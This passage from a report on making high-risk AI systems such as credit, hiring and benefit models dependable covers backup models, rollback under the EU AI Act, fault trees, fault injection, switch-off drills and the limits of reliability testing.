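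An earlier version is sometimes unavailable because companies that offer models over the internet retire old ones. A provider that has built a hiring system on such a model then cannot restore it. To avoid this, the provider can negotiate a fixed version and a long notice period, or use an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. After three years, however, a stored model may not recognise new job titles, and the software around it may contain security flaws that attackers have since learned to exploit.

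### Standby systems and second suppliers

A backup model also has to be ready when the bank needs it. Engineers distinguish three degrees of readiness.

| Standby | Condition | Typical time to take over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Running and receiving the same inputs | Seconds or less | Costs nearly as much as the main system, and a bad input can stop both |
| Warm | Installed and partly running | Minutes | May lack recent data or enough computing capacity |
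| Cold | Stored, but not running | Hours or days | Nobody may have checked lately that it still starts |

A robot that must decide within a fraction of a second needs a hot standby, but a warm one is usually enough for loan applications. If the main system and the standby read the same configuration files, the standby could receive each new file a day later. A faulty file like Cloudflare's would then stop only the main system, although the standby would always be slightly out of date.

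A second supplier protects against the failure or withdrawal of the first, as long as the two do not depend on the same company. If each supplier's service were down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages were independent, both would be down together for 13 minutes a year. If instead a fifth of each supplier's outages came from a cloud company that both use, they would be down together for nearly nine hours a year. Two suppliers that both send their traffic through Cloudflare could have become unreachable together on 18 November.

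The second supplier may also lack capacity. When a large AI company has an outage, many of its customers will turn to the same few competitors, much as Waymo's cars all requested confirmation at once. The bank should therefore reserve capacity by contract. Demand can stay high even after a repair. Half an hour after Cloudflare restored the earlier file, a backlog of login attempts was still overloading its customer dashboard.

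A second supplier's model needs its own testing before it may take over. A prompt written for one model may work badly with another, and a confidence score of 0.9 can correspond to quite different error rates in the two models. The bank has to recalibrate the threshold for declining cases and measure how many mistakes the models share, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It could run the second model in shadow mode on 5% of its cases, or 500 a day. If reviewers checked all of these and found no serious failure in six days, the bank could be 95% confident that the rate of such failures was below about 0.1%. It could then continue with a smaller sample to keep the evidence up to date as both suppliers change their models.

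### How the AI Act treats changes

Before release, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. In the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer continues to use the system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

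As Schnurr explains, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A bank that connects a second model to its supplier's credit system during an outage could therefore immediately take on all the provider's duties.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A credit model that changes only when its provider retrains it each quarter may not qualify. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

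Neither provision mentions rollback. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has interpreted them, but the definition suggests these answers:

| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an assessed version with its original settings | Probably not | The assessment already covers this version |
| Return to an assessed model with newer prompts or thresholds | Possibly | Nobody has assessed the combination |
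| Switch to a second model that the initial assessment covered | Probably not | The provider planned and tested the change |
| Switch to an unassessed model | Probably | Nobody planned the change, and it is likely to affect accuracy or robustness |

An earlier assessment may no longer be valid. If the provider replaced the old version because it broke the rules, going back to it would break them again. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most five years for regulated products and four for systems that are high-risk because of their use, unless the provider has it extended.

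The simplest solution is to assess the backup together with the main model. Providers of hiring and credit systems carry out the assessment themselves, so they don't have to wait for an outside body. For biometric systems, an outside body must take part if no harmonised standard is available. Article 46 lets authorities allow an unassessed system for a limited time, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. A hospital might qualify for this exception, but a bank whose supplier is offline probably would not.

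It can be hard to tell whether even a planned update is a substantial modification. Schnurr considers an employer that retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups, and a supplier that replaces the underlying language model. Either change might be substantial, depending partly on what the initial assessment anticipated. For comparison, Schnurr cites the EU's "Blue Guide" to product rules. Under that guide, an unforeseen change is substantial if it alters the nature of the hazard or raises the risk, and providers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Under a similar approach, a provider that adds a second model would have to retest the system's accuracy but perhaps not its logging.

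Staged release fits this system poorly, because a new version makes real decisions as a test of whether it is good enough. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate procedure under Article 60. If an update is a substantial modification, even a 1% stage may need either that procedure or a completed assessment. Schnurr warns that a strict reading would burden companies that test frequently, and that a loose one could undermine the Act. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, but the warning about a loose reading runs against their likely interests.

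*Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it had not issued as of June 2026. The guidelines could remove much of the doubt by stating whether a rehearsed return to a previously assessed version counts as a modification.

### The American approach to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. Its final guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then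 make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes may still need one.

The FDA reviews the plan, whereas the provider of a European hiring or credit system assesses its own. This matters because providers have a reason to write vague plans. Schnurr points out that they can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad one may spare them later assessments. An outside reviewer can reject a plan that allows a switch to any model the provider considers better.

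A plan of this kind could cover going back to an earlier version as well as upgrading to a new one. The maker of an automated insulin pump, for example, could name the previous dosing algorithm as a permitted replacement, set the conditions for switching back to it, and specify a test to confirm that it still reads the current glucose sensor correctly.

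## How are the protections combined and tested as a whole?

A provider that tests the model, the trigger, the reviewers and the backup separately may still not know how they will work together. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the robustness duty covers the whole AI system, whereas machine-learning research mostly studies models.

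A hypothetical agency uses a model to decide who is eligible for housing benefit, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The model handles 10,000 cases a day. A trigger based on its confidence refers 800 of them to 20 reviewers, who together can complete up to 960 a day.

### A plan for each foreseeable fault

| Fault | What detects it | What happens to the cases | Who acts | How normal operation resumes |
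|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure about a case | Confidence threshold | Any existing benefit continues during the review | Reviewer | The model carries on with other cases |
| An income record is missing or late | Check for empty fields | The case waits, and the software never reads a blank as zero | Clerk contacts the employer or claimant | The model decides once the record is complete |
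| The input form has changed | Daily count of unusual inputs and of refusals | Automatic refusals and cuts stop | Duty manager and provider | The model passes a test on 500 checked cases from the new form, then restarts in stages |
| The model is unavailable | Three requests in a row with no answer in 30 seconds | Renewals continue at last month's amount, urgent new claims go to reviewers, and the rest wait | Duty manager | The model answers test cases correctly, then works through the queue |
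| An update has made the model worse | Comparison with the old version on the same cases | The old model, prompts and thresholds return together | Provider | A corrected version passes the cases that exposed the fault |
| Reviewers have too many cases | Queue longer than two days | Urgent claimants receive a provisional payment | Duty manager calls in reserve staff | The queue stays below one day for a week |

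When the form changes, the system stops only refusals and cuts, because a wrongful payment usually does much less harm than a wrongful stoppage. The last column, which gives the condition for resuming, is easy to neglect. Without that condition, staff with a long queue will be tempted to restart the model before anybody has fixed it.

### What the layers achieve together

Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases, or 200 a day. The trigger catches 60% of these errors (120), and reviewers correct 80% of those (96). The trigger misses 80 errors and the reviewers leave 24, so 104 decisions a day remain wrong, or 1.04%. If $e$ is the model's error rate, $t$ the share of errors the trigger catches and $r$ the share of those that reviewers correct, the share of decisions that remain wrong is

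$$e(1 - t\,r).$$

If overload halves the reviewers' success to 40%, the result is 1.52%.

Multiplying the three failure rates (2% × 40% × 20% = 0.16%) would be right only if the reviewers checked every case. They never see 9,200 of the 10,000, so even perfect reviewers would leave 0.8% of decisions wrong.

The 1.04% also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add. The model is right in 680 of the 800 cases they receive. If they wrongly overturn 2% of those 680, they create about 14 new errors a day, and the total rises to 1.18%.

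A bigger problem is an event that weakens several layers at once. Suppose a new form asks for monthly income instead of weekly, but the model still reads the figure as weekly. Most claimants now seem to earn about four times as much as they do. The model may refuse them with high confidence, so the trigger catches fewer errors, and reviewers who look at the same field may misread it too. Nolte and colleagues mention a similar change in medicine, where a new X-ray machine can alter the images a model receives.

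| What the new form affects | Decisions that remain wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.04% |
| Only the model, which is now wrong in 10% of cases | 5.2% |
| Only the trigger, which now catches 20% of errors | 1.68% |
| Only the reviewers, who now correct 40% | 1.52% |
| All three | 9.2% |

The three separate increases add up to only 6.3%, so a provider that tested by weakening one layer at a time would miss about a third of the damage.

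Multiplying probabilities also makes days when all three layers do badly look much rarer than they are. If each layer had a bad day once in 20 working days, independently of the others, all three bad days would coincide about once in 32 years. But if a careless change to the agency's form gives all three layers a bad day, and the agency makes two such changes a year, they will coincide twice a year.

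The agency may also take days to notice a form change. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Crashes took 12 minutes to detect on average, but failures in which the system kept producing plausible, wrong outputs took 4.2 days. If the agency takes four working days to notice each form change, eight days a year account for 7,360 wrong decisions, or 23% of the year's total.

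### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures combine to produce an unwanted outcome. The analyst starts with that outcome and works backwards through its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. In the agency's tree, a wrong model decision reaches a claimant if the model is wrong AND nobody corrects it. Nobody corrects it if the trigger misses the error OR the reviewer does. With the figures above, this gives

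$$0.02 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.0104.$$

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to trace a failure back only one step at a time. An analyst who jumps from "the claimant received no decision" to "the model was offline" will overlook the possibility that the model produced a decision and another program lost it.

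The handbook also shows how much common causes matter. Suppose a system fails only if three components all fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is 1 in a billion, but a beta factor of only 1% raises it to about 1 in 100,000.

The analyst can enter the common cause as a separate event, joined by an OR gate to the branch for independent failures. In a complex tree, it often works better to put the event beside each component it affects, using the same name each time. If one event has two names, the software will treat it as two independent events and multiply their probabilities. For example, the form change could easily appear as "unfamiliar input" under the model and "missed alarm" under the trigger.

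As a rule of thumb, the handbook recommends including common causes wherever identical active components back each other up. That is too narrow for learned components, since different models often make the same mistakes. The size of this effect is also hard to estimate, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes as a challenge even for models deliberately made different. The agency can partly avoid the problem by calculating the tree once for normal days and once for days after a form change. Weighting the two results by the number of days gives 1.30% for the year.

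Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, drew a fault tree for a hospital where a model helps doctors interpret scans. An AND gate joins a wrong model output to the doctors' failure to notice it. The researchers conclude that the hospital could in principle put all its effort into the doctors' review, but advise using several barriers. The gate gives the right probability only if the doctors' miss rate comes from cases where the model was wrong, because doctors may miss more errors after seeing a wrong suggestion.

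Mercolli and colleagues also score each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. In their example, an unreliable model scores 240 and a hardware failure 5. They admit that the scores are subjective and question whether multiplying them makes sense. The method is still useful for deciding what to examine first.

### Injecting faults on purpose

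A fault tree contains only the faults somebody has thought of, and many of its figures are guesses. Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds.

| Injected fault | Test at the agency | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Put monthly incomes in the weekly field | An alarm sounds and automatic refusals stop |
| Missing feature | Delete the number of children | The case waits for the information |
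| Delayed output | Hold back the model's answer for 40 seconds | The system ignores the late answer if it has already referred the case |
| Unavailable model | Block every request | Renewals continue and urgent claims reach a reviewer |

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that injected faults into the connection between AI agents and the outside tools they use. The tools returned errors or wrong values, answered late or never answered. The researchers based the mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. They made 1,350 runs, a third with faults. The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of the two models tested was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller one. The agents still finished more than 90% of the runs with faults, so an operator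 who monitored only whether they finished would have noticed little.

The score fell partly because of the choice of faults. About two-thirds of the faults were tools that returned an error every time. An agent cannot complete a task with a tool that never works, so the best it can do is report the problem.

Paul and Nandy tested protections on a system with six components, using 23 kinds of fault. One protection was a "circuit breaker", which cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and sends a fallback response instead. It reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Checks on output quality caught 73% of silent failures. The researchers injected the same kinds of fault that the protections were meant to handle, so the protections will probably do less well against faults that nobody foresaw.

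Other recent work suggests ways to design the tests. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests plausible but wrong outputs separately, because they cause no ordinary error message. *ContinuityBench* (2026) simulates an unavailable model in 150 conversations, each with a preset failure point and replacement, so that two designs can be tested on the same failures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) recommends injecting faults in several layers at once and checking whether the monitoring finds the original cause. For the agency, this would mean changing the form on a day when the reviewers are already busy.

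Deployers can run some of these tests themselves. Mercolli and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep their own test set, including corrupted inputs, and rerun it periodically and after every software update. The agency could do the same with a few hundred invented claims whose correct answers it knows.

### Switching the AI off

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists ways to verify that a system is accurate, robust and secure, as Article 15 of the AI Act requires. These include stress tests, fault injection and a check that the system has a human fallback, meaning a mechanism for transferring control to a person. Such a mechanism can exist without anyone being able to use it, so the agency should also switch the model off on purpose and see whether a person can take over.

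The idea of switch-off drills comes from "chaos engineering", which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to the Simian Army, a set of tools that Netflix used to cause failures in its own live systems. The agency needs to be more careful than Netflix, because late rent matters much more than an interrupted film. There seems to be no published study of switch-off drills for AI systems, but the agency's figures suggest two kinds of drill.

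The agency could withhold the model from a random 1 in 100 cases every day. The reviewers have enough spare time for these 100 cases, and the results would show how well they decide without the model. This would not test a full outage, so the agency could also switch the model off for an hour. Assuming an eight-hour day, about 1,250 cases would build up in that hour. The reviewers would need nearly eight working days to clear them in their spare time, so they should decide only the urgent ones and leave the rest for the model when it returns. Existing payments should continue throughout, and somebody must be able to end the drill immediately.

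Switching the system off completely can reveal problems that are hard to find on paper. For example, staff may be unable to open the files without the model's software, or the restarted system may pay some claimants twice.

### What testing cannot show

Ordinary error rates are fairly easy to test. If 1.04% of the agency's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 104 errors, give or take 20. Very rare failures are harder to test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

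Testing can miss rare failures even in a redundant system. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. If shared failures actually occur once in 100,000 hours, it fails over 300 times as often, yet a year of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure.

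Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. The agency can also replay old cases quickly, but somebody has to establish the correct answer to each one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate what a period without failure proves. If nothing else is known about the system, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ after working without failure for a time $t_0$ is

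$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After ten years without a disastrous payment error, the agency therefore has an even chance of another ten without one, but only a 9% chance of another hundred. A good record with similar systems adds only limited assurance. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded in all ten of its uses has about a 92% chance of succeeding again.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers become more important. They reject a single numerical limit for all systems. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) describes the costly analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

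A provider of redundant AI can therefore claim an error rate that it has measured for the whole system under stated conditions. It should not infer a rate of 1 in 10,000 from having two models that are each wrong 1% of the time. A claim that errors are extremely rare needs other support, such as a simple component that engineers can verify. For example, the agency's payment software could refuse to end any existing benefit without an officer's approval.

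### When the protection causes the failure

Each added component can also fail. Suppose the agency's model is unavailable for ten hours a year. A standby that takes over nine times in ten would cut this to about one hour. But if the system also switches to the standby needlessly once a month, interrupting work for 45 minutes each time, that adds nine hours a year, and the agency has paid for a standby without reducing the total time lost.

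Paul and Nandy describe two cases in which protective software caused the damage. In one, a system designed to retry after a tool failed kept retrying for a weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges, although the tool's response was malformed and retrying could not help. In the other, a check on a confidence threshold silently discarded 23% of results after the threshold changed slightly when passed between two programs. This explanation may be incomplete, because most software would store the two published values, 0.85 and 0.85000000000000001, as the same number.

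At the agency, a check like that would leave 2,300 people a day without a decision. Comparing the 10,000 cases received with the 7,700 approved, refused or referred would reveal the gap. Retries need a limit and a rule for errors that retrying won't fix.

Protection also takes time and computing power. In Paul and Nandy's system, the quality checks added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and giving each component its own resources raised peak memory use by 18%. The delay makes no difference to a benefit claim, but it is too long for a robot that must check its surroundings every 50 milliseconds.

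### What the provider should record

The AI Act requires technical documentation with dated and signed test reports. For the agency's system, the provider would include the fallback plan and the fault tree, give the source of each figure and mark any guesses. For every injected fault, it would list the software version and the expected and actual responses, including for tests that the system failed. It should report the combined error rate along with the test conditions, such as the version of the form and the number of reviewers. The provider cannot run the agency's switch-off drills, but it can specify in its instructions how often to hold them and ask for the results.
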